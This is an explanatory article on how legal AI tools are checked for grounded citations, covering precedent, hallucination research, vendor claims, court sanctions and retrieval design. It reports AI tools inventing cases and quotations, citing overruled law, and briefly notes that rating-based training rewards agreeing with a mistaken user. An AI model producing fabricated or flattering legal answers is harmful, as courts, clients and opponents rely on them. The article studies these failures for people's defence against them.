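# Groundedness and verification of AI used in legal work

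## What it means for a legal statement to be grounded

A statement of law is grounded when it comes with a source that exists, applies to the question and supports what the statement asserts. Lawyers and people without lawyers now use AI systems to research the law and draft briefs, memos and advice. These systems write fluently, but the sources they cite can be wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known example, lawyers filed decisions that ChatGPT had made up. A real case that does not support the sentence it follows can do as much damage as an invented one, and it takes longer to notice.

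### Authority and precedent

Lawyers use "authority" to mean any source of law that they can cite for a legal statement. Authority includes statutes, agency regulations and court rules. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, it also includes past court decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that courts give the past an unusual weight. A court that is subject to a precedent must follow it even if it believes the earlier court got the law wrong, whereas a person who doubts their own earlier decision can simply reconsider it.

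Which courts a decision binds depends on rank and place. A federal trial court in the United States must follow the court of appeals for its region, or circuit, and the English Court of Appeal must follow the UK Supreme Court. Most appeal courts must also follow their own earlier decisions unless they have grounds to overrule them. Outside its own line of courts, a decision is only persuasive. A federal judge in California may find a ruling from the appeals court in New York convincing, but is free to reject it. Textbooks and dissenting opinions do not bind any court. The statement "a court has held X" is therefore incomplete unless the reader knows which court held it and where the present dispute will be heard.

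Only part of a court's decision can bind later courts. In a typical judgment, the court recites the facts, identifies the disputed question of law, reasons about it, rules on it and announces who wins. The holding (English lawyers call it the *ratio decidendi*) is the proposition of law that settles the disputed question. Other remarks are *obiter dicta*, things said in passing, and later courts may disregard them. Opinions also report what the parties argued and did, which is not the court's view. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led test of AI research tools sold to lawyers, reports that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research misread such a passage. The tool stated that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the online game Second Life, but in the passage it cited, the court was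 describing an announcement by Linden, the defendant.

Judges rarely label their holdings, so finding one takes judgement. In a famous Scottish case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the manufacturer was liable to her without any contract between them. The holding could be a rule about drinks, about things people consume, or about any article that can injure if someone makes it carelessly, and the reader has to work out which from the whole judgment. A later court can also "distinguish" a precedent by pointing to a difference in the facts and ruling more narrowly, which leaves the precedent as good law for other cases. The limits of a holding are also less firm in practice than in textbooks. The legal scholar Randy Kozel observes that lower federal courts in the United States regularly follow broad pronouncements of the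 Supreme Court that go beyond any strict holding.

Precedents can also stop being law. A court with the power to do so may overrule an earlier decision, and the new rule normally applies to past events too. The US Supreme Court seldom does this. Murrill (2018), writing for the Congressional Research Service, notes that the Court asks for some "special justification" beyond disagreement with the earlier reasoning before it overrules a constitutional precedent. The National Constitution Center's *A Short List of Overturned Supreme Court Landmark Decisions* cites a Library of Congress estimate that the Court overruled itself in 232 cases between 1810 and 2020. Other decisions lose their force when a legislature amends the statute they interpreted or a higher court reverses them on appeal.

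The text of an opinion does not change when a later court overrules it, so nobody can tell from the opinion alone whether it is still good law. Lawyers check this with a citator, such as Shepard's (LexisNexis) or KeyCite (Thomson Reuters's Westlaw), which records how later decisions treated a case and marks the case accordingly. A red flag in KeyCite means that the case is no longer good law on at least one point, though the rest may still be valid. Because the mark applies to the whole case, a case with no warning can still contain a paragraph describing law that is no longer valid.

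### How a language model comes to invent a case

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text which words tend to follow which. Given a question, it computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It does not look anything up as part of this procedure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model which fits its training text well will produce some errors even if every sentence in that text is true. Its error rate is at least roughly twice the rate of mistakes it would make if used to sort valid statements from invalid ones. That sorting is hopeless for facts such as people's birthdays, which, unlike spelling, follow no pattern a model can learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a model that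 has completed only this first stage of training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say when it doesn't know, but most of the tests that developers use award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

Case citations mix the two kinds of fact, because their form follows a pattern but their details are arbitrary. *Kontrick v. Ryan*, 540 U.S. 443 (2004), consists of the parties' names, the volume and page of the printed reports, and the year. Legal text contains many citations in this form, so a model reproduces it easily. But which case begins on page 443 of volume 540 is as arbitrary as a birthday, and the training text may contain the citation for an obscure decision only once or never. The model may then produce a citation with the correct form and the wrong details.

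*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises two further explanations. One is a mathematical proof that no language model can be right on every possible input. The other is that training on human ratings rewards agreement with the user, which may help to explain why a model goes along with a mistaken question. However, there is also evidence that larger models have fairly reliable internal signals of their own uncertainty, which a developer could in principle use.

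### Correctness and groundedness

An answer to a legal question can be wrong about the law or about its sources, so Magesh and colleagues scored the two separately. They count an answer as correct if it is factually right and relevant to the question, incorrect if it contains any inaccurate information, and a refusal if the tool declines to answer or replies with something irrelevant. A correct answer is grounded if its key propositions refer validly to relevant legal documents, misgrounded if it misreads a source or cites one that does not apply, and ungrounded if it cites nothing for those propositions.

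Their example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court held that it does in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015). *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) is the source of the warnings American police give suspects and has nothing to do with marriage.

| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right exists, citing *Obergefell* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
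| The right exists, citing *Miranda* | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| The right exists, citing nothing | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No such right exists | Incorrect | Not scored | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Not scored | Incomplete |

The second and third rows contain the same true sentence about the law. Magesh and colleagues treat the *Miranda* answer as worse because it falsely claims that *Miranda* supports the sentence, whereas the answer without a citation makes no claim about sources. The uncited answer is incomplete because it omits the authority a lawyer needs. Their scoring is generous in one respect, since an accurate answer still counts as correct if it covers only part of the question.

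Commentators disagree about how much harm a misgrounded answer does. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Mike Dahn, then head of product management for Westlaw, rates the risk from a wrong reference in an otherwise right answer as low, since researchers notice it when they read the law cited. Magesh and colleagues consider misleading citations to real sources potentially more dangerous than invented cases, since they are subtler. Both views depend on how the reader checks the citation. A search shows within seconds that an invented case doesn't exist, but when the case is real and has a plausible title, the reader has to open it, read it and compare it with the statement to find the problem. Dahn's view holds for lawyers who do all of that, though he points out that the lawyer in *Mata* had read none of the cases he cited.

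### Faithful to the documents, or supported by the law

Computer scientists use "grounded" more narrowly, to mean that an answer keeps to the documents supplied to the model, whether or not they were the right ones. Many legal AI tools find these documents by searching a collection, then have a language model write an answer from them, a design called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Measuring groundedness in this sense helps engineers separate the model's mistakes from the search engine's, and they can check it by comparing the answer with the documents. Magesh and colleagues use the word in the legal sense, to mean that the law governing the question supports the answer. If a tool retrieves a case from the wrong jurisdiction and summarises it faithfully, its answer is grounded in the computer-science sense but not in the legal sense.

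Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when the United States or a federal agency is a party. If the search finds only the first provision and the model answers "30 days" and cites it, the answer matches the supplied text but is wrong for this person, who on day 40 might give up an appeal that was still open. If the opponent had been a private company, the same answer with the same citation would have been grounded in both senses.

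The example also shows that support comes in degrees. The rule supports "ordinary civil appeals are due in 30 days" and does not support "your appeal is due in 30 days". Taranukhin and Shwartz propose seven labels where Magesh and colleagues have three:

- direct support;
- support by a stated legal inference;
- partial support;
- contradiction;
- silence on the point;
- a source that is out of scope;
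- unsettled law.

They tried the scheme on 42 pairs of claim and authority, drawn from 18 short answers that they had written themselves. That is enough to show that the labels can be told apart, but not to measure how often real systems fail in each way. Magesh and colleagues concede that groundedness may lie on a spectrum. An overruled case, which they score as misgrounded, may still give a lawyer a useful place to start.

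### What people have meant by "hallucination"

Vendors and researchers have used the popular word "hallucination" for different things. In an interview quoted in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Dahn of Thomson Reuters said that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", explaining that one then seldom sees "a made-up case name or a made-up statute", so his claim was about fabrication. Magesh and colleagues point out that a few months earlier another Thomson Reuters executive had defined hallucinations as responses that sound plausible but are completely false, which is a much broader definition. By August 2024 Dahn wanted to replace the word with "errors", because people often define hallucination narrowly as fabrication, while customers worry at least as much about real cases that are wrong for the question. His view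 of the terminology is similar to that of the Stanford researchers.

In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, Serena Wellen, LexisNexis's vice president of product management, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" but added that this was "not perfection". Jeffrey Pfeifer, the company's chief product officer, told LawNext that "linked" means the user can review the reference through a hyperlink. If a citation has no link, he said, the company could not validate it against its own data. He also said the Stanford researchers had taken "a wider position" on what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis later reworded the post. The new version, Wellen's *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (2024), calls the linked citations "verified and reliable" and says the validation step confirms that the cited cases are real.

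A link to a real case does not guarantee that an answer is correct or that the case supports it. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided. When asked about the standard for reviewing abortion restrictions, it gave the "undue burden" test of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in *Dobbs* in 2022. It linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court had overturned and that carried a positive Shepard's symbol. The tool had taken its answer from a description of *Casey* in *Reynolds*. Magesh and colleagues observe that if a cited case only had to exist, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* under every answer would be free of hallucinations.

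Recent marketing relies more on other terms. LexisNexis (2025) describes its citations as "real, verifiable, and linked". Thomson Reuters calls its rebuilt assistant CoCounsel "fiduciary-grade", which, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, means among other things that the lawyer can trace every citation to a linked source and read it. These properties help a lawyer find the sources, but the lawyer still has to check them.

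Researchers have also blurred the term. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports that Magesh and colleagues found "fabricated citations" in 17 to 33 percent of responses, but that range counted every incorrect or misgrounded answer. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) uses "intrinsic" hallucination, in which a model is given the right legal materials and still misstates them. This category is a failure of groundedness in the computer scientists' sense, and it excludes the veteran's deadline. The definition in *Hallucination-Free?*, an answer that is incorrect or misgrounded, fits legal work best because it covers all of these failures. "Fabricated citation" can then mean only a reference to an authority that does not exist.

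### Six checks

Several groups have classified the ways legal citations fail. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) draws its examples from Chinese law, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) works from court cases about faulty filings, and Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight failure modes. Their categories differ in number and name, but most can be reduced to six things a reader can check about a statement and its source.

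1. **The authority exists.** *LexAgentHallu* gives the example of a model citing Article 1300 of China's Civil Code, which has 1,260 articles.
2. **The quotation is in it.** The words should appear in the source, at the page or paragraph cited. One American court has warned that it will disregard case citations that give no exact page.
3. **It supports the statement.** Article 1062 of the same code is real but governs the joint property of married couples, so it is no authority for a rule about their joint debts. For a case, this check includes telling the holding from a passing remark or a party's argument.
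4. **It is still good law.** A citator answers this for the case as a whole. The reader must also ask whether the passage relies on older law that has fallen, as the passage in *Reynolds* did.
5. **It applies in this court and at this date.** The veteran's deadline fails here. So does a trial court's order from California if someone offers it as controlling law in British Columbia.
6. **No important authority against it is missing.** Nobody can settle this by reading the cited source, because the problem lies in what the answer omits. Dahn accepts that when an answer is entirely wrong, a review of the sources it cites does not always bring the error to light. It takes a fresh search.

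A legal argument can pass all six and still lose. Lawyers may properly ask a court to extend or change the law. Taranukhin and Shwartz consider such an argument acceptable if it describes the current law accurately, presents the change as a request and discloses the authority against it.

Verifiability is a reader's ability to carry out these checks, with reasonable effort, on each important statement. For lawyers' tools, Taranukhin and Shwartz offer a workable test of importance, which is whether the statement would need authority in a memorandum, brief or advice letter. For tools used by the public, they ask whether a reasonable person might act differently because of the statement. Verifiability is separate from groundedness. A sound statement that cites a 200-page judgment without a page number is grounded but hard to verify. If a misgrounded statement has an exact link, a reader can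 easily check it and find that it fails.

Users need more than citations. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, use the term "epistemic access" for the ability to see what evidence supports a claim and how strongly, to understand why the system selected it, and to challenge the result. Magesh and colleagues found many instances in which Westlaw's tool stated a proposition from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. They suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written its text and leaves out any case with a red flag. If so, readers have no cited case to check for the statements most likely to be false.

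## Why legal work demands checkable sources

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca answered that he had sued too late. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a response citing court decisions to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the trial judge, Castel, later traced where those decisions had come from. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the response, normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. He asked it for case law supporting his argument and then typed "show me more cases", and ChatGPT made the decisions up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury after reading it for style and grammar,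 without looking up any of the cases.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions. Castel ordered LoDuca to produce them, and LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over a man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. LoDuca and his colleague admitted the truth only in late May, after Castel threatened sanctions. Castel imposed a single penalty of $5,000 on the two men and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He added that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the truth soon after Avianca objected.

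Castel also listed the harms that fake judicial opinions cause to opponents, courts, clients and the judges whose names appear on them. His list covers much of the argument for checkable sources, and later cases show which parts of it are sound.

### What depends on the source

A statement of law carries weight in court because a legislature or a court made it. A judge who hears only that a council must house someone while it reviews his case cannot tell whether Parliament or any court said so. Sarah Forey, then a trainee barrister, made roughly that claim to the English High Court for Frederick Ayinde, who was seeking emergency housing. According to *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), she cited five cases that do not exist. The reference number she gave for one belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates. When the council's solicitor wrote that he could not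 find the cases, Forey drafted a reply calling the errors "cosmetic", and Ayinde's solicitors sent it.

Forey later argued that the legal principles were sound and that other cases supported them. Her side compared the citations to a wrong label on a tin that holds the right product. Sharp, giving the court's judgment, found that this "entirely misses the point". Forey had also misstated the law. She wrote that a council was required to provide accommodation during a review, but under the statute it "may" do so. The real case she eventually said she had meant concerned a different subsection. The council's lawyers could show these errors because they checked the sources.

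Sometimes a filing states the law correctly but cites false sources. *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* (Bobb, 2026) describes *Dec v. Mullin*, in which the federal appeals court in Chicago only admonished a lawyer. The false citations were few and did not affect the merits, and the lawyer accepted responsibility. A sound argument may therefore reduce the penalty for false citations, but it does not excuse them.

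Sharp recounts a tax case that shows why checkable sources matter. In *Harber* (2023), a taxpayer without a lawyer relied on nine invented tribunal decisions. When the tribunal told her it could not find them, she asked how it could be confident that the tax authority's cases were genuine. The tribunal replied that the authority had supplied a full copy of each one and that anyone could look them up on public websites, which she had not known existed.

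Judges and opponents also depend on what lawyers tell them. American courts generally decide disputes on the arguments the parties bring, and they expect the briefs to lead them to the relevant law. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn* (Bush, 2026), Glenn Whiting had sued several times over an incident at a city fireworks show. His lawyers' briefs in three appeals to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan, contained more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations. The court did not count typos or sloppy references. One brief cited *Jones v. Hamilton County* to support the claim that people without a lawyer cannot face sanctions under a particular statute. The volume and page given lead to an unrelated case about unfair competition, and the real *Jones* decision upheld sanctions under that statute. A brief also cited a supposed appeal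 decision, *Berg v. Knox County*, that no other document on Westlaw cited.

The judges had to verify every citation. They ordered the lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, to supply copies of the cases and to explain how they had checked the citations and whether they had used AI. The lawyers refused, arguing among other things that the order was void because no judge had signed it. The court made them pay the other side's legal fees and double costs for all three appeals, fined them $15,000 each and referred them for possible discipline. It did not sanction Whiting because it had no evidence that he took part. The court also did not establish whether AI had produced the citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog.

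Opponents often catch such errors. Avianca's lawyers and Haringey's solicitor both flagged them, and a footnote in the city's brief prompted the inquiry in *Whiting*. But opponents do this work at their own or their clients' expense, and other readers can miss the problem. The second case in the *Ayinde* judgment concerned Hamad Al-Haroun, who was suing Qatar National Bank for £89.4 million. He did legal research with public AI tools, and his solicitor copied the results into a witness statement without checking them. According to the solicitor's side, a barrister saw the papers and advised against the application but did not mention that any authorities were false. A judicial assistant then went through 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. One of the false authorities bore the name of the judge who was reading the papers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*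 (2026) adds that the public sees only the errors that somebody noticed and a court reported.

The harm to clients is harder to trace. In *Whiting*, the judges thought that some genuine case law might have supported the appeal, which suggests that the client lost arguments he could have made. Bobb reports that false quotations delayed a criminal appeal in *United States v. Farris*. But in a third case, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the side that filed the false material won. Shawn Jaffer, a lawyer, and his firm had appealed to the Fifth Circuit against an order to pay about $33,000 in sanctions. Heather Hersh, a member of the firm, signed a reply brief with 16 invented quotations and 5 other serious misstatements of law or fact. The brief attributed nearly all the quotations to real cases and one to the opponent's own brief. The court set the sanctions order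 aside on other grounds.

Hersh attributed four of the invented quotations in her brief to *Fox v. Vice*, a real Supreme Court case about legal fees. Whiting's lawyers had attributed three different invented quotations to the same case. Hersh at first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases", so the judges read the summaries on free legal databases and did not find the quotations in any of them. They concluded that she had used AI to write most or all of the brief and had not checked it. They ordered her to pay $2,500 and said that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been candid.

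False citations harm opponents and courts more reliably than they harm clients. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that exposed their false citations. A federal magistrate judge in New York complained that he had to survey the law on AI misconduct when he should have been resolving a routine procedural question.

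Lawyers also fear that a false case, once a court has printed it, will turn up in later decisions. Castel unintentionally tested this when he attached the text of *Varghese* to his order. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the text and added links from its citations to other false cases. Within days, both had replaced the text with an image. Three years later, the only other court that had cited *Varghese* was the one in *Fletcher*, which cited it as a warning.

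A case that a judge has publicly exposed as fake is therefore unlikely to spread, but an error that no one notices is more dangerous. Judges have been misled by AI errors too, and according to Bloomberg Government, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee criticized two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. If a judge adopts a false statement of law in a ruling, others can then cite a real case for it, and a reader who checks only that the case exists will miss the error.

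### What the person who signs must do

*Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal trial courts, requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every written motion and similar paper. Whoever presents the paper certifies that they have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and that their legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. An invented case is neither existing law nor such an argument. The certification continues after filing, so a lawyer who learns that a citation is false and keeps relying on it breaks the rule again.

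Castel cites earlier decisions that Rule 11 does not justify sanctions merely because a lawyer misstates the law or makes an argument that is unlikely to succeed. The usual test is objective, so an honest belief is no defence if a reasonable inquiry would have corrected it. O'Connor, writing for the US Supreme Court in *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), applied the same test to clients who sign papers alongside their lawyers. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. When a judge raises sanctions without a request, as in *Mata*, the federal appeals court for New York requires proof of bad faith. Castel found bad faith partly because LoDuca had made no inquiry at all. Castel thought an inadequate inquiry might only have been unreasonable.

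LoDuca's case also shows that a signature does not prove the signer has read anything. It does identify someone to hold responsible, which matters because nobody can discipline software.

Appeal courts have rules of their own. Bush relied on a rule against frivolous appeals, and Elrod on one against "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar". Both also relied on the inherent power of courts to police abuse. The Fifth Circuit had earlier considered a rule requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text. Many of the 13 public comments called this unnecessary because lawyers already had a duty to file accurate papers, and the court dropped the idea. Florida's Supreme Court, however, has since required filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

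Lawyers also answer to their profession. Most American states base their conduct rules on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). The competence rule requires the knowledge, skill and thoroughness the work needs. The candour rule forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or leave one uncorrected. It also requires them to disclose controlling authority against their client if the other side has missed it. Because the candour rule depends on knowledge, a lawyer who innocently files an invented case may break only the competence rule at first, but staying silent after the opponent's letter points out the problem breaches the candour rule. The supervision rules make senior lawyers responsible for seeing that juniors and non-lawyers work to the same standards.

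ABA Formal Opinion 512, which the association's ethics committee issued in July 2024, applies these rules to generative AI. It is advisory and does not bind the states. Lawyers need not become experts in the technology, but they need a reasonable understanding of what the tool they use can and cannot do. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. Under the opinion, lawyers should review the tool's output for court papers, including citations, and correct any errors before filing. Bush adopts a California court's more exact formula that a filing should contain no citation the lawyer has not personally "read and verified".

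English barristers and solicitors have similar duties of honesty, competence and candour. Under these duties, Sharp says, anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports or a reputable publisher's database. The same duty applies when someone else did the research, whether a trainee or, as in Al-Haroun's case, the client. Haringey Law Centre, which represented Ayinde, had never routinely checked barristers' citations. Sharp also expects heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warns that courts will ask whether they have.

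The court referred Forey and both solicitors to their regulators. An earlier judge had already ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. Sharp thought Forey's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, because either she had deliberately cited false cases or her sworn denial of using AI was untrue. The court chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and questions remained about her supervision, but it warned that this decision was "not a precedent". *Ayinde* does not forbid the use of AI. *Responsible Legal Augmentation*, a peer-reviewed article on the case, reads it as rejecting both prohibition and uncritical use.

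### Outside the lawyer's brief

These decisions concern court papers, where a judge and an opponent may notice a mistake. A letter of advice is often read only by the client, who is paying for it because they cannot judge the law. Sharp says explicitly that the duty to check applies before a lawyer uses AI research to advise a client. Rule 11 does not cover advice that never goes to court, so the consequences come through negligence claims and complaints to regulators. Court sanctions are therefore almost no guide to how often such advice is wrong.

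Contracts raise a different problem because they seldom cite cases. A reviewer has to confirm that a clause says what the parties agreed and complies with the statutes that govern it, or that a summary matches the contract it describes. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set by hand and found its summaries accurate. That approach can suit a large review in which the client accepts some risk of error, but it does not suit a brief, because the judge may rely on any one of its citations.

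People without a lawyer certify their papers under Rule 11 as lawyers do, though what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances. They account for about 60 percent of the American cases in the best-known database of AI errors in court filings. They owe no professional duties and have no licence to lose, but Elrod notes that courts can still sanction them, and mentions one who had to pay Amazon's costs of answering his false citations. English courts can punish them too, though in *Olsen* (2025), which Sharp summarises, a judge "somewhat reluctantly" decided against contempt proceedings over an invented case because he doubted that anyone could prove the appellants knew it was false.

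In another English case, *Zzaman* (2025), a tax tribunal advised people in this position to ask an AI tool for the specific paragraphs that support its answer, tell it not to answer if unsure, and ask it for the weaknesses in their case. Sharp doubted that the last two instructions materially reduce the risk, and called checking the output against an authoritative source "the critical safeguard".

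Rule 11's certification requirement covers papers presented to a court, not the rulings judges write. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in December 2023, tells them to check any information from an AI tool before relying on it, and describes such tools as a poor way to find new information that they cannot verify independently. The main remedy for a judge's mistake is a correction or an appeal. Both require a party to notice the mistake, and an appeal also takes money and time. Readers are more inclined to trust a ruling than a brief, so a judge has at least as much reason to check as a lawyer does.

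### Should AI only have to match a human lawyer?

Lawyers made mistakes before chatbots existed, and judges make them too. In a study by the testing company Vals, the lawyers who served as a baseline got some research questions wrong. The appendix to *Ayinde* reports that Judge Castel imposed $5,000 on each of two lawyers and on their firm, but the three shared one penalty. One view is therefore that an AI system should be judged by whether people make fewer errors with it than without it, and that insisting on near-perfection may mean rejecting a tool that would have improved the work.

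The objection is right about tools but wrong about what the courts require. Castel and Bush required a person to look at the source before vouching for it, and lawyers who have never used AI have the same duty. Neither judge demanded perfection, and Bush expressly set aside mistakes that could come from sloppy drafting. The slip in *Ayinde* also shows why sources are useful when people make mistakes. The appendix names the case, so a reader can open Castel's order and correct the figure in a few minutes.

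Comparing error rates helps a firm choose between tools, but it cannot replace checking the sources. Suppose that one in every hundred citations from an excellent tool is false and that the errors are independent. A brief with 30 citations then has about a 26 percent chance of containing at least one false citation (1 − 0.99³⁰). The person who signs the brief would still have to open all 30 sources, because they cannot tell from the error rate which citations, if any, are false.

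The kinds of error differ too. A lawyer who misreads a case has usually had it in front of them, while putting an invented case before a court used to take some effort. Sharp mentions a barrister who, years before ChatGPT, went to prison for 12 months for deliberately causing a fake authority to reach a court. Schwartz got his fake authorities with a few short prompts. The judges in *Whiting* and *Fletcher* found that false citations take far more work to expose than to generate. The difference is smaller for wholly invented cases, which a search exposes quickly, than for false quotations from real ones. Elrod observes that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations. The person filing the document is in the best position to prevent either error, since they can check each source once, before an opponent and a judge both have to.

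Cost is the more serious objection. Schwartz's firm had neither Westlaw nor Lexis, and Haringey Law Centre is an overstretched charity. Critics had a similar worry when a stricter version of Rule 11 took effect in 1983. *Reasonable Inquiry Under Rule 11*, a law review note from the period, raised the question of whether it would be "a Litigant's Roadblock". Ten years later the rule-makers kept the duty to inquire but made sanctions discretionary and added the 21 days for withdrawing a paper. AI can also help people who would otherwise have no help. Damien Charlotin, the French lawyer who maintains the database of AI errors, told Bloomberg Government that AI has improved access to justice even though many of the false citations come from people without lawyers.

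*Ayinde* convincingly explains why lawyers can be expected to check their sources even without paid subscriptions. Forey could have searched the National Archives' website for free or used the library of her Inn of Court, the professional body every barrister belongs to. Sharp treated the lack of paid subscriptions as marginal mitigation at most, and thought that a charity with vulnerable clients had even more reason to maintain standards.

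The answer is less convincing for people representing themselves. They too can use free databases to check whether a case exists and contains a quotation. But deciding whether its holding supports their argument takes training, and the leading citators, which show whether a case is still good law, are commercial products. It is fair to expect everyone to check that cases and quotations are real, and to penalise people without lawyers less severely when they misjudge whether a case supports their argument or is still good law. Relaxing the first requirement would not help them much, because an invented case cannot win their argument. As the tribunal in *Zzaman* warned, unchecked AI material raises litigants' hopes and wastes everyone's time.

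## How retrieval is used to ground answers, and where it fails

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model relevant legal texts to answer from, instead of relying on what the model learned in training. This makes invented cases much rarer, but errors can still enter at every step from the document collection to the written answer.

Since *Dobbs*, American courts have applied rational basis review to decide whether a state's restriction on abortion violates the federal Constitution. This standard requires little more than that the legislature had a legitimate reason for the law. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the standard in 2024, both Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave the overruled "undue burden" test of *Casey*. Lexis+ AI had relied on an unsuitable passage from *Reynolds*. Ask Practical Law AI cited three articles that all discuss the reversal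 of *Casey*, so it seems to have found suitable documents and then contradicted them.

### Building and dating the collection

The designer first decides what the system will search. Ask Practical Law AI draws only on articles by the publisher's own lawyers. These explain the law and take later changes into account, but many legal questions have no article that answers them. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search cases, statutes and regulations directly. They can answer far more questions, but their collections contain decades of opinions applying law no longer in force. Deleting an overruled case such as *Casey* would not help much, because the many opinions that quote it would remain.

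Statutes need dates as well. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) points out that an amending statute usually gives only the new wording. Someone therefore has to apply the amendments to establish what a section said on a given day. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of the resulting versions. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) needed old versions of German statutes for an experiment and used unofficial texts from a private website.

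A collection that holds only the current text of a legal code cannot answer questions about the law that applied to past events. Keeping a complete copy of the code after every amendment solves this, but a search may then return the same unchanged section many times and crowd out other material. Storing each section's versions separately, with the dates each was in force, avoids both problems but takes the most work to maintain.

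### Cutting documents into passages

Opinions and statutes are long, so the system splits them into passages and searches those. Short passages allow a precise match and are easy to check, but long ones preserve the context that gives a sentence its meaning. Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) tested maximum passage lengths from 1,024 to 8,192 characters in *CanLegalRAGBench*, a benchmark built on Canadian case law. Longer passages generally worked better, though the effect varied with the search method.

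De Martim shows how splitting a legal text in the wrong place can separate a rule from what it covers. Article 150 of Brazil's constitution forbids governments to tax certain bodies. The prohibition appears near the top of the article, and a sub-item further down lists "religious entities and temples of any cult". A passage containing only the sub-item names these bodies but omits the prohibition. In a judicial opinion, the missing words might be "the defendant argues that" or "before the Supreme Court changed the rule". A passage from *Reynolds* that sets out the *Casey* test can look like current law when it is separated from the rest of the opinion. Some systems reduce the risk by adding the headings or governing clauses to each passage.

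### Searching by words and by meaning

The older way to search is by keyword, usually with a formula called BM25. It scores a passage for each word it shares with the question. Rare words count for more, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a correction for length keeps long passages from ranking higher just because they contain more words. BM25 is good at finding section numbers, case names and technical terms. It fails when the question and the source use different words for the same thing.

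Embedding search is meant to find relevant passages even when they use different words from the question. A model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the question in the same way and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A tenant who asks about being "kicked out" can then find a judgment about eviction.

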